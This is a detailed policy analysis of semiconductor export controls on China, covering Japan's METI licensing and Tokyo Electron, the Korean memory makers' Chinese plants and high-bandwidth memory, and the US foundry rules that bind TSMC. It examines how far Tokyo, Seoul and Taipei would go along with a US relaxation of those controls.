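METI has a simpler licensing procedure for exports to 42 destinations, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Exporters can get a bulk licence, which covers many shipments, for most sales of the newly controlled items to these places. For China, METI offers one only for repeated sales to one customer with which the exporter has a continuing relationship. Otherwise the exporter must apply for each sale separately and submit the contract, plant layout drawings and, if METI asks, a certificate stating how the customer will use the machine.

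Japan can change which countries are on its list of most trusted export destinations. It put South Korea back on the list on 21 July 2023, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023), two days before the equipment controls took effect. Japan had removed South Korea in 2019 and reinstated it only after relations between the two governments improved. China has never been on the list, and a bargain over chips is unlikely to put it there.

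### What Japanese companies supply

Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, sells equipment for deposition, etching and cleaning, as well as coater/developers, the machines that spread the light-sensitive coating on a wafer and develop it after exposure. In 2025 it had 91 percent of the world market for coater/developers and 23 percent of the market for dry etching tools, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned.

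Screen specialises in cleaning equipment, and Lasertec in tools that inspect EUV masks. Canon makes older kinds of scanner, which the 2023 scanner entry does not cover. It also makes a machine that stamps patterns onto wafers.

Nikon is the Japanese company that matters most to the Dutch controls, because it is ASML's only rival in immersion scanners. China has bought most of its immersion machines from ASML and some from Nikon, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. If the Dutch government refused to license more of ASML's machines, China could still buy some from Nikon unless METI refused too. Nikon is a much smaller supplier, so it could not quickly replace ASML, and a factory would have to adapt its production to a different machine.

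### Tokyo Electron's business in China

Tokyo Electron's dependence on China peaked in 2024 and has fallen since. Its financial year ends in March.

| Period | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2024 | Above 40% |
| April–June 2024 | 50% |
| January–March 2025 | 34.3% |
| Year to March 2026 | 34.1% |
| January–March 2026 | 27% |

AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* gives the figure for the year to March 2024, and its *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* gives the one for early 2025. Envalith gives the share for the latest full year. The 50 and 27 percent figures come from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as cited in a Chinese article, *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (齐, 2026).

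Total sales in the year to March 2026 were a record ¥2.44 trillion, so even after the decline, Chinese customers spent roughly ¥830 billion, or more than $5 billion. Worldwide sales from Tokyo Electron's field solutions business, which includes parts and upgrades for installed machines, rose 16 percent from a year earlier to ¥626 billion, about a quarter of all sales.

### Named buyers and servicing

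An American company needs a licence to sell the Chinese chipmaker SMIC a cleaning tool for a factory that makes advanced chips, even if the tool is not on the American control list, because US rules also cover the buyer and the use. A Japanese company selling the same kind of tool normally needs no licence if the tool is not on Japan's control list, unless it is for weapons or certain military purposes. Japan's list of named buyers is too narrow to change that, and as of March 2025 no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies under controls like those of the American Entity List, according to Allen and Goldston.

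Japan's controls on servicing also depend mainly on whether the machine is a listed type. Exporters need METI's permission to provide technology for using listed machines, and the 2023 amendment covers software designed for their use. The Cabinet order's category includes components and accessories, but a part needs a licence only if the ordinance specifies it. Unlisted machines are largely free of these requirements.

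Japan has no counterpart to the American rule on engineers who support advanced chipmaking in China, so METI would have nothing to relax if Washington dropped it. Japanese law does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work in another country's chip industry, according to Hogan Lovells.

Japan also has little control over a machine once it leaves the country. METI does not generally require a licence if the buyer later re-exports it. METI can ask the original exporter to agree to report such a transfer, but Hogan Lovells describes this as a goodwill agreement. If a bargain allowed Japanese tools only into certain inspected factories, METI would have to write that condition into the original licence and rely on the exporter, or on inspectors in China, to notice if a tool moved.

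### No public position on the MATCH Act

American toolmakers and their supporters in Congress want to close these gaps. Their bill, the MATCH Act, could affect several Japanese companies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, alongside ASML. An early version would also have restricted sales throughout China of cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. Tokyo Electron and the American company Lam Research make these tools. TrendForce reported that the sponsors had dropped that provision by the time a House committee prepared to vote in April 2026, but had kept a requirement for licences to service machines in certain factories.

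Japan and the Netherlands declined to comment publicly on the bill in the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The Dutch government has since campaigned against it and won the support of Germany, France and three other EU members at a meeting on 30 November, Xinhua reported. As of early December 2026, the Japanese government does not appear to have taken a public position.

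This silence does not imply support. Japan has no equivalent of the EU to campaign through, and it relies much more directly on the United States for its defence, so its officials may prefer to object in private. They may also hope that a bill aimed mainly at ASML will pass without doing much harm to Japanese companies, or that the Dutch will stop it for them.

### What METI would have to change

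METI can let relief reach Japanese tools in several ways, and none requires a new law.

The simplest way for Japan to relax its controls would be to approve more licence applications. Japan has no presumption of denial for Chinese buyers, so METI could start with the next application without reversing a declared policy. For sales to an established Chinese customer, it could issue a bulk licence so that the exporter would not have to apply for each machine. The exporter would have to show METI that it had a working compliance system.

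METI could also remove an item from the list or narrow its description by amending the ordinance. The 2023 tightening, which took 114 days, is a rough guide to the timing. METI published its proposal on 31 March, took public comments until 29 April, issued the final text on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. Loosening the controls could be quicker because exporters would need little time to prepare.

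A change to the ordinance would be harder to limit to China, because the list applies to all destinations. If METI removed a type of etching tool from the list, exporters could ship it almost anywhere without a list-based licence, and METI could not easily restore control over machines already exported. Individual licences would let METI approve exports to particular factories and stop approving them if relations worsened, so it would probably choose them even if Washington asked for something more permanent.

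For many unlisted Japanese tools, METI would have nothing to change, because they can already go to Chinese factories without its permission.

### Whether Japan would welcome the sales

Japan may have a commercial reason to favor looser controls. Its five leading toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion) of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), which draws on Nikkei. That was down just over 10 percent from the year before, the first decline on record. Sales fell by almost 20 percent for the three that make equipment for building circuits on wafers (Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric). Screen still sees large opportunities in China because its customers there have begun to mass-produce high-performance chips.

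Export controls only partly explain the decline. Tokyo Electron attributed its high Chinese sales in the year to March 2024 to customers investing in factories for older chips, which are not the main target of the controls. When China's share of its sales fell in early 2025, the company said that some shipments had gone out early and that investment by newer Chinese customers had peaked. METI cannot restore that demand by granting licences.

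It also can do little about Chinese competition. Chinese chipmakers must now reportedly buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and the target for older types of chip is due to rise to about 70 percent by 2027. The Japanese research firm MIR estimates that the Chinese share of the value of wafer-stage equipment doubled between 2021 and 2025. Jun Okamoto, a consultant at KPMG, expects foreign companies' share to keep falling.

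Relaxing the controls would help Japanese companies most with advanced tools, where METI's restrictions apply and Chinese suppliers are further behind. The Chinese company AMEC, for instance, has only started to test etching tools for 14-nanometre chips at SMIC. Japanese companies might see relaxed controls as a last chance to win customers before Chinese rivals catch up. But each machine they sold would help Chinese chipmakers advance, and Chinese toolmakers could study it.

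Japanese companies might lose if the United States relaxed its controls, because Applied Materials and Lam Research could again compete with them for Chinese orders. Tokyo Electron would be even worse off if its American rivals could sell China the advanced tools on Japan's control list and it could not. It would then have good reason to press METI to relax Japan's controls too, even if it had never wanted Washington to relax its own.

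The AI boom has made these concerns less urgent. In October 2026 Tokyo Electron forecast that its annual operating profit would rise by 87 percent to ¥1.17 trillion, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, said there were no signs of demand slowing. In an interview described in TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025), he had predicted that equipment for advanced chips would make up for the decline in China. A government that wanted to keep its controls would therefore face less resistance from industry than in 2023 or 2024, though the pressure could return if AI investment fell sharply.

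### The dispute with Beijing

Relations between Japan and China have been bad since November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that its military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Beijing has responded with trade measures, some aimed at companies that matter to the chip industry.

In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, citing national security, according to Hsiao's *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026). Both lists concern dual-use goods.

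In September China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane to pay cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent, as Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. Chipmakers use the chemical to form thin films on wafers, and Japan is the leading producer of the very pure kind they need. Beijing said that Japanese exporters, which include Shin-Etsu Chemical, had sold it at unfairly low prices. The deposits are provisional while China investigates. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and said Tokyo would respond appropriately.

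This dispute weakens the commercial case for relief. If METI approved more sales of advanced tools while these measures were in force, Takaichi's opponents could accuse the government of rewarding Chinese pressure. Because the dispute began over Taiwan, Japanese officials also have a direct reason to worry about how China might use its chips in a military conflict. As in the Dutch case, limits on AI computing would not fully address that worry.

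Japan might agree to license some equipment for export to China if Beijing removed Japanese companies from its lists and dropped the deposits on dichlorosilane. American negotiators could include those terms in a wider agreement, but only if they brought Japan into the talks early enough, because Washington could not credibly promise China Japanese tools without first asking Tokyo.

In July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced a visit to Beijing with almost no warning to the Japanese government, an episode known in Japan as the Nixon shock. No Japanese official seems to have publicly complained about being left out of a possible bargain over chips. Even so, it would be awkward for Tokyo if Washington bargained over these controls during Japan's own dispute with China.

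Japan depends on American protection, so it would be unlikely to refuse outright if a US president asked for help in person. METI could meet such a request by approving a limited number of licences for familiar customers, perhaps beginning with parts and software for machines already in China. It could do this without publicity and slow approvals again if Beijing imposed new measures. A public endorsement or a change to the control list would probably have to wait until China eased its pressure on Japan.

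## South Korea: memory makers with factories in China

The Dutch and Japanese governments license machines that their companies want to sell to China. South Korea's two big chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, buy such machines and install many of them in factories they own in China, which requires American permission. They also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need and which US rules keep from Chinese customers. Washington could relax its restrictions on either equipment or HBM without a Korean licence, but the two changes would affect Korea's largest industry very differently.

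### The factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND storage chips. SK Hynix makes DRAM, or working memory, in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, according to Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. Samsung makes about 40 percent of its NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes 30 to 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi, according to a South Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권*. SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel for $9 billion in 2020 and took it over shortly before the United States introduced its controls.

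Memory factories need new machines even if they don't expand. NAND makers cut their costs by stacking more layers of storage cells, so that the same area of silicon holds more data. Each new generation needs better etching and deposition tools. A plant that can only maintain its old machines will still produce chips, but competitors will gradually undercut it.

### Validated end-user status

For years the Korean plants avoided most of the licensing paperwork. In 2007 the Commerce Department created a "validated end-user" category, which lets listed foreign factories receive approved types of American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) shows entries on the list going back to 2010 for SK Hynix's Wuxi subsidiary and to 2013 for Samsung's Xi'an subsidiary.

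That October 2023 rule made the status far more valuable by letting both plants receive everything subject to US export law except EUV equipment and its parts, software and technology. It also exempted them from the US restrictions on advanced chipmaking imposed a year earlier, including those on support by US citizens. The EUV exception matters more for the DRAM plant in Wuxi than for the NAND plant in Xi'an, because chipmakers use EUV for the newest DRAM but not for NAND.

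In return, the companies had to use the goods only for civilian purposes, get US approval of their customers, keep records and report to American officials, according to *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS said it had consulted the Korean government closely, but a committee of US departments made the decision. The status did not replace licences from other governments, so a scanner on the Dutch control list still needed Dutch approval to go to Wuxi.

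### Revocation and the annual licences

On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it was ending the arrangement. Its *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and objected that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The description fits the 2023 expansion, but the Korean plants had held the status since well before Joe Biden took office.

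The formal rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed all three plants from the list on 31 December 2025. It listed the Dalian plant under its old name, Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). BIS expected the change to produce about 1,000 more licence applications a year. It planned to approve licences for what the companies needed to operate their existing factories, but not for anything that would expand capacity or upgrade technology.

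In practice, Washington replaced the status with annual licences. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported on 30 December 2025, a day before the status ended, that both companies had licences for 2026. They would have to apply again every year from 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). The licences limit quantities.

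The line between replacing a tool and upgrading a factory is not always clear. If a worn-out etching tool is no longer on sale, its replacement may be able to cut deeper holes, which a factory needs to add layers. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing production lines, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool*. Either the American licences leave some room for this or the companies are relying partly on tools that do not need a licence.

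### The failed bargain over Dalian

In 2026, SK Hynix asked to go beyond maintenance and fill empty space in the Dalian plant with American tools. It wanted to use the revenue to help pay for factories in the United States. Its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time.

Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, seemed excited about the investment, but Kessler still opposed sending tools that would upgrade or expand production in China. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on American investment there, and was waiting for Commerce to decide.

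Solidigm dropped the New York project on 4 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The Dalian licences had still not arrived. The delay may not have been the only reason, since one source also blamed the weakening NAND market. Even so, the episode suggests that the Commerce Department takes its rule against expansion seriously, since it held to the rule when an allied company was offering one of the largest factory investments in the United States.

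SK Hynix was also negotiating a separate licence to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. As of early December, no 2027 licences appear to have been publicly confirmed for any of the three factories. They could still come, since the 2026 approvals became public only in the last two days of 2025. But the companies have to plan production without knowing which machines they can receive in January.

### American control of Korean HBM

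High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to a processor so that it can read data from them very quickly. Korean companies held about 90 percent of the world HBM market in December 2024, when the United States restricted HBM sales to China.

The US requires a licence for any HBM stack that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, and every stack then in production exceeded that limit, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. BIS (2024) mentions a licence exception for some HBM, so the control is not quite a total ban. The control applies to HBM that suppliers sell separately, while memory already in the same package as an AI processor falls under the rules for the processor. When Washington allows Nvidia to sell such a processor in China, Korean memory can go with it without approval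 from any Korean official.

US export controls apply to HBM made in South Korea through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Asia Business Daily explains that South Korea did not get the exemption given to the Netherlands and Japan because it had not adopted equipment controls as strict as the American ones. The exemption covers only chipmaking equipment, so if South Korea qualified, its toolmakers might no longer need American licences, but Samsung and SK Hynix would still need them for HBM.

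The Korean trade ministry played down the effect at the time. Its officials said SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia and Samsung's sales of less advanced HBM to China were a small part of its HBM revenue, according to DIGITIMES. They added that the two governments were in close contact and would try to prevent unexpected business losses, but they did not promise a matching Korean ban.

### What Korean law controls

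South Korea licenses exports of "strategic items", which include arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list largely follows the international export control regimes. In July 2026 the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources proposed to update the list in line with those regimes and to simplify licence applications, according to the law firm BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026).

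Samsung sold HBM to China before the American ban, which suggests that Korean law allowed ordinary exports of it in 2024. No Korean rule published since then appears to prohibit these exports, so only American law seems to block them. The Korean government could still stop a sale for weapons or military use.

The South Korean government has more power over know-how than over finished chips. The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets it block transfers of important technology abroad. In a CSIS paper, Allen and Goldston cite an American industry association's finding that Seoul has used the law "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers to mainland China. It did so to protect Korean companies' competitiveness, even where the technology had no direct link to weapons.

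This law could affect Samsung and SK Hynix's own factories in China. If the United States allowed SK Hynix to install tools in Wuxi for a newer generation of DRAM, the company would also need to transfer the manufacturing process from Korea, which might require the South Korean government's approval. The government would probably agree if it trusted the company to keep the process secret.

| What China would receive | American approval | Korean approval |
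|---|---|---|
| American tools for Samsung and SK Hynix factories | Commerce, and in some cases the Treasury | None for the tools; possibly for technology from Korea |
| American tools for Chinese memory makers | Commerce | None |
| HBM made in Korea | Commerce | Apparently none for ordinary commercial sales |
| Chipmaking tools made in Korea | Commerce, if US rules cover the tool and buyer | A licence, if the tool is on the Korean list |
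| Protected Korean memory technology | Commerce, if it falls under US law | Review under the industrial technology law |

Washington can therefore lift its ban on HBM, restore validated end-user status, or let American toolmakers supply Chinese memory companies, all without asking Seoul. *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urges South Korea to impose its own restrictions on some advanced technology exports to China. If Seoul added HBM to its export control list, the American ban would become harder to evade, but a later US president would need Seoul's agreement to offer Beijing Korean HBM.

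### Competition from YMTC and CXMT

Korea's interest in relief is quite different from Dutch or Japanese interests, because Samsung and SK Hynix have to compete with a growing Chinese memory maker, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can earn money by selling it machines.

The Chinese company YMTC has overtaken Samsung in share of the Chinese NAND market, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 정 reports.

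| Company | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |

The two Korean companies lost 5.5 percentage points between them, and other suppliers lost about as much. YMTC made these gains while on the US Entity List, so American controls have not stopped it from growing. They may even have helped it by making it harder for the Korean factories to modernise. It is unclear from these figures how much of the shift this explains, because Chinese customers may also prefer a domestic supplier.

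YMTC is growing at a bad time for its rivals. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November 2026, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. If YMTC could buy more American tools, it could add to the oversupply.

CXMT is the main Chinese competitor in DRAM. Because HBM is made of DRAM, a stronger CXMT could eventually threaten the most valuable part of the Korean memory business too. Relaxing the equipment controls would help CXMT reach that point sooner.

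The effect of relaxing the ban on HBM itself is harder to judge. Experts in The Korea Times' *US export ban on China-bound HBM likely to have mixed impact* (2024) thought the ban could benefit Korean companies in the long run by slowing Chinese chip development, but that they would also lose potential customers. If Samsung could sell HBM freely in China, it would win orders, and Chinese AI companies would have less reason to help CXMT develop its own. They might still do so, since Washington could reimpose the ban at any time.

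The controls have also hurt Korea's wider chip trade. Kim, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, estimated their effect with a gravity model, a standard method that predicts trade between countries from factors such as their size and distance apart. Kim found that the controls reduced Korean semiconductor exports, with memory among the worst affected, and lowered memory prices per unit. Some of that trade might return if the controls ended, but Korean companies would face stronger Chinese competitors for it.

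Korean commentators see the same trade-off in the MATCH Act. The bill would burden Korean companies' factories in China but also slow CXMT and YMTC, according to 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*. The effect on Samsung and SK Hynix would depend largely on whether Congress exempted their plants. They would benefit most from easy access to tools for themselves and strict controls on their Chinese rivals.

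### Leaks of Korean technology

Korean fears about Chinese competition also come from a series of criminal cases. In June 2023, prosecutors indicted a former Samsung executive accused of stealing factory plans to build a copy of a Samsung chip plant near the company's real one in Xi'an. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the alleged leak of Samsung's 10-nanometre-class DRAM process to CXMT.

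Making a DRAM chip takes hundreds of steps. A competitor can learn how to carry them out from a stolen process description, but still needs machines capable of the work. If looser equipment controls let CXMT buy better machines, information it had obtained from Korea might become more useful. Limits on AI computing power would not prevent this, since CXMT could use the same machines to make memory for phones and laptops.

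### Whether Seoul would go along

The Korean government would almost certainly welcome relief for the factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. Longer licences would help even if the ban on expansion stayed. Without them, Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese tools that cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, in case the United States tightens its rules on exports and maintenance, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). If they bought many of these tools, Chinese toolmakers would gain two of the most demanding customers in the industry.

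Seoul would probably also accept a US decision to allow some HBM sales, especially of older types. Samsung could gain customers, and the government has not made its own security argument for the ban. The government might be more cautious about the newest HBM because of Chinese competition in AI and because it would not want to act before its main military ally.

Looser controls on tools for CXMT and YMTC would be much less welcome in Seoul, especially if Washington let Chinese companies buy machines that it had refused SK Hynix for its factory in Dalian. South Korea has no legal way to block sales of American, Dutch or Japanese machines, but it could lobby Washington against them, and Samsung and SK Hynix could reconsider investments that the White House wants.

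It would have reason to keep such objections private. China's State Council Order No. 835 allows Beijing to punish companies that cooperate with foreign laws or sanctions it considers harmful, and to seize their assets in China. China has so far used the order to obstruct European subsidy investigations. Korean chipmakers have far more to lose in China than most foreign companies. Chinese state media have also tried to exploit the dispute over Dalian. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes a *Global Times* commentary that urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

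Washington could make relief for Chinese memory makers easier for Seoul to accept by offering Samsung and SK Hynix multi-year licences that allow some upgrades. It could do this on its own authority for American tools. Park argues that the United States should offset the uneven costs its export controls impose on allies, and Korea could demand the same if relaxing the controls imposed costs on it. But the Commerce Department would first have to give up the position it held throughout the talks over Dalian.

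## Taiwan: TSMC and the rules on making chips for Chinese customers

A Chinese company can design an AI processor without owning a factory or chipmaking equipment. It can pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, to make the chips. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to Allen and Goldston.

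US rules limit what TSMC may make for Chinese customers. Taiwan has its own export controls, but they appear not to restrict most of the orders that the US rules block. Washington could therefore relax its foundry rules with much less allied help than it would need to let China obtain a Dutch lithography scanner.

### Buying chips instead of machines

TSMC owns EUV scanners, which the Dutch government has kept out of China. A Chinese customer that can order chips from TSMC gets much of the benefit of those scanners even though they stay in Taiwan.

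Huawei relied on TSMC to make its chips until 2020, including its first Ascend AI processor, the 910A, in 2019. When TSMC stopped working for Huawei to comply with US controls, Huawei temporarily left whole lines of business, and its revenue fell by 23 percent between 2019 and 2021.

Chinese companies can order chips from a foreign foundry instead of making them in China, so American negotiators would have to consider foundry orders and equipment sales together. If they capped the number of scanners China could buy but let Chinese designers order freely from TSMC, the cap would do little to limit China's supply of AI chips. If they kept Chinese designers from ordering those chips from TSMC but relaxed the equipment controls, Chinese foundries such as SMIC could eventually make the chips themselves, though it might take them years to install the machines and use them well.

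Foundry access is also easier to withdraw than equipment. TSMC can halt an order within days, while a scanner in Shanghai keeps working for as long as its owner can maintain it. Beijing would probably value machines more in the long run, because they would make China less dependent on a foundry that Washington can bar from supplying it.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC says it has shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, Taiwan News reports. But in October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a silicon die that TSMC had made. The die matched a design that TSMC was manufacturing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to The Japan Times (2025).

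Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimates that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to that design and that they probably ended up with Huawei, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* reports that Huawei got enough silicon for about a million processors with two dies each. The two figures are roughly compatible if Huawei lost some dies to defects.

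TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips made at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo has denied any connection to the Huawei case and gave TSMC what it described as evidence of this.

The department also investigated TSMC, which could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The department had taken no formal action when the possible fine became public in April 2025. For comparison, the hard-disk maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 after shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives.

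In October 2025, a year after TSMC cut Sophgo off, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei was presumably using dies it had stockpiled before the cutoff. If a future bargain opened TSMC to Chinese customers and then collapsed, Washington could likewise end new production but not recover what TSMC had already delivered.

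Besides Sophgo, another suspected gap involved the Chinese company Bitmain. In August 2024 DSET, a research institute that the Taiwanese government funds, reported that Bitmain had designed and built controlled AI chips with help from Taiwanese engineers who worked for it remotely. TSMC made the chips, and another Taiwanese company, ASE, packaged them.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

The United States began restricting AI chips by performance in 2022, so TSMC had to judge whether a customer's design exceeded the limits. A foundry cannot easily tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. Under US guidance from October 2023, a chip was considered suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and came with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

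The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that this was not enough. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it noted that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order modest dies from a foundry and have another company combine several into one powerful processor. Contracts might bar the foundry from studying the design, and even with the design file, it might struggle to judge the chip's performance.

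The Bureau therefore switched to facts that a foundry can check. It presumes that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip if the foundry makes it at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or uses transistors that are not flat. TSMC then needs an American licence to supply the chip to a Chinese customer unless it can overcome the presumption. The January 2025 rule allowed three ways to do so:

1. **A trusted designer.** The Bureau lists 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers from Taiwan and certain partner countries can count as "authorized" if they give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which it passes to the Bureau every quarter.
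2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry puts the die into its final package outside China and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
3. **Packaging by an approved company.** The same limits apply, but one of 24 approved packagers confirms the count. ASE and TSMC are both on the list, and none of the 24 has its headquarters in China.

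A company based in China, or with a Chinese parent, cannot become an approved or authorized designer. The Bureau reasoned that such a company might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Chinese designers could therefore overcome the presumption only by meeting the conditions on packaging and the transistor limit.

The Bureau does not expect anyone to count transistors individually. The foundry estimates the number for each die:

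transistors on a die = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

The first figure is the highest density the manufacturing process allows. If a package contains several dies, the foundry or packager adds their totals together.

### A Chinese order, step by step

Suppose a company in Shanghai sends TSMC a design for a 7-nanometre processor with an area of 250 square millimetres. The company is not on any American list. If the process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, the die counts as having 22.5 billion.

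Under the rules in early 2026, the presumption applies to this order because the chip is below the 16/14-nanometre line. TSMC cannot rely on the designer's word, because the designer is Chinese. But if TSMC packages the die in Taiwan, it can confirm that the total is under 30 billion transistors, which removes the presumption. TSMC can then ship the chip without a licence, as long as the chip's actual performance is also below the American limits.

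If the company wanted two of these dies in one package, the total would be 45 billion transistors and TSMC would need a licence. TSMC would also need one if the company asked for loose dies to package at an unapproved plant in Shanghai, because nobody the Bureau trusted could confirm what the final product contained. That requirement addresses the kind of diversion seen in the Sophgo case.

| The Chinese company's order | Early 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
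|---|---|---|
| One 7 nm die, packaged by TSMC in Taiwan (22.5 billion transistors) | No licence if performance is below the limits | Licence |
| Two such dies in one package (45 billion) | Licence | Licence |
| One such die, packaged by an unapproved company in China | Licence | Licence |
| A 28 nm chip without HBM or advanced packaging | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |

By comparison, Nvidia's A100, a 2020 AI processor that TSMC also makes at 7 nanometres, has about 54 billion transistors. Chinese designers could therefore legally get useful but fairly small AI chips from TSMC, though they might link many of them in a data centre.

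### The November 2026 change

The Bureau left the rule mostly unchanged for over a year. In April 2026, it gave designers from Taiwan and partner countries until 31 December, instead of 13 April, to apply for approval (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). After that date, a designer that has applied can keep its authorized status for only 180 days while it waits for a decision.

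In June, two US senators, one from each party, urged the government to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). The Bureau had just said that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips, including Nvidia's, to those subsidiaries.

Under the much stricter rule that took effect on 19 November, TSMC can no longer ship an advanced chip to an affected Chinese customer without a licence, even after checking the chip's specifications. TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customer gets a licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Affected Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that use no HBM or advanced packaging.

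TSMC is also checking more closely who owns its customers, who packages their chips and which routes the chips are shipped by, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe or Southeast Asia. Samsung's foundry has reportedly suspended some shipments too.

One source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, the new rule cut off a supply that China was using, and Beijing could ask Washington to restore it. Washington could do so by reinstating the packaging route or by licensing individual orders, either of which would be faster than supplying and installing machines.

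### What Taiwanese law controls

Taiwan's export controls rest on Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act, which covers "strategic high-tech commodities". The International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, runs the system. Taiwan bases its main list of civilian goods with military uses on the EU's.

Unlike the Dutch and Japanese controls, Taiwan's equipment control explicitly names China, as a restricted destination for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment. Taipei Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 the ministry proposed requiring licences for 18 more items, including advanced chipmaking equipment. The change took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Hamamoto's *Taiwan SHTC List*. Taiwan is not a major supplier of such machines, so it could not do much to block a US relaxation of equipment controls by refusing these licences.

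The government also keeps a list of foreign buyers. On 10 June 2025 it added 601 names, including Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries. That brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

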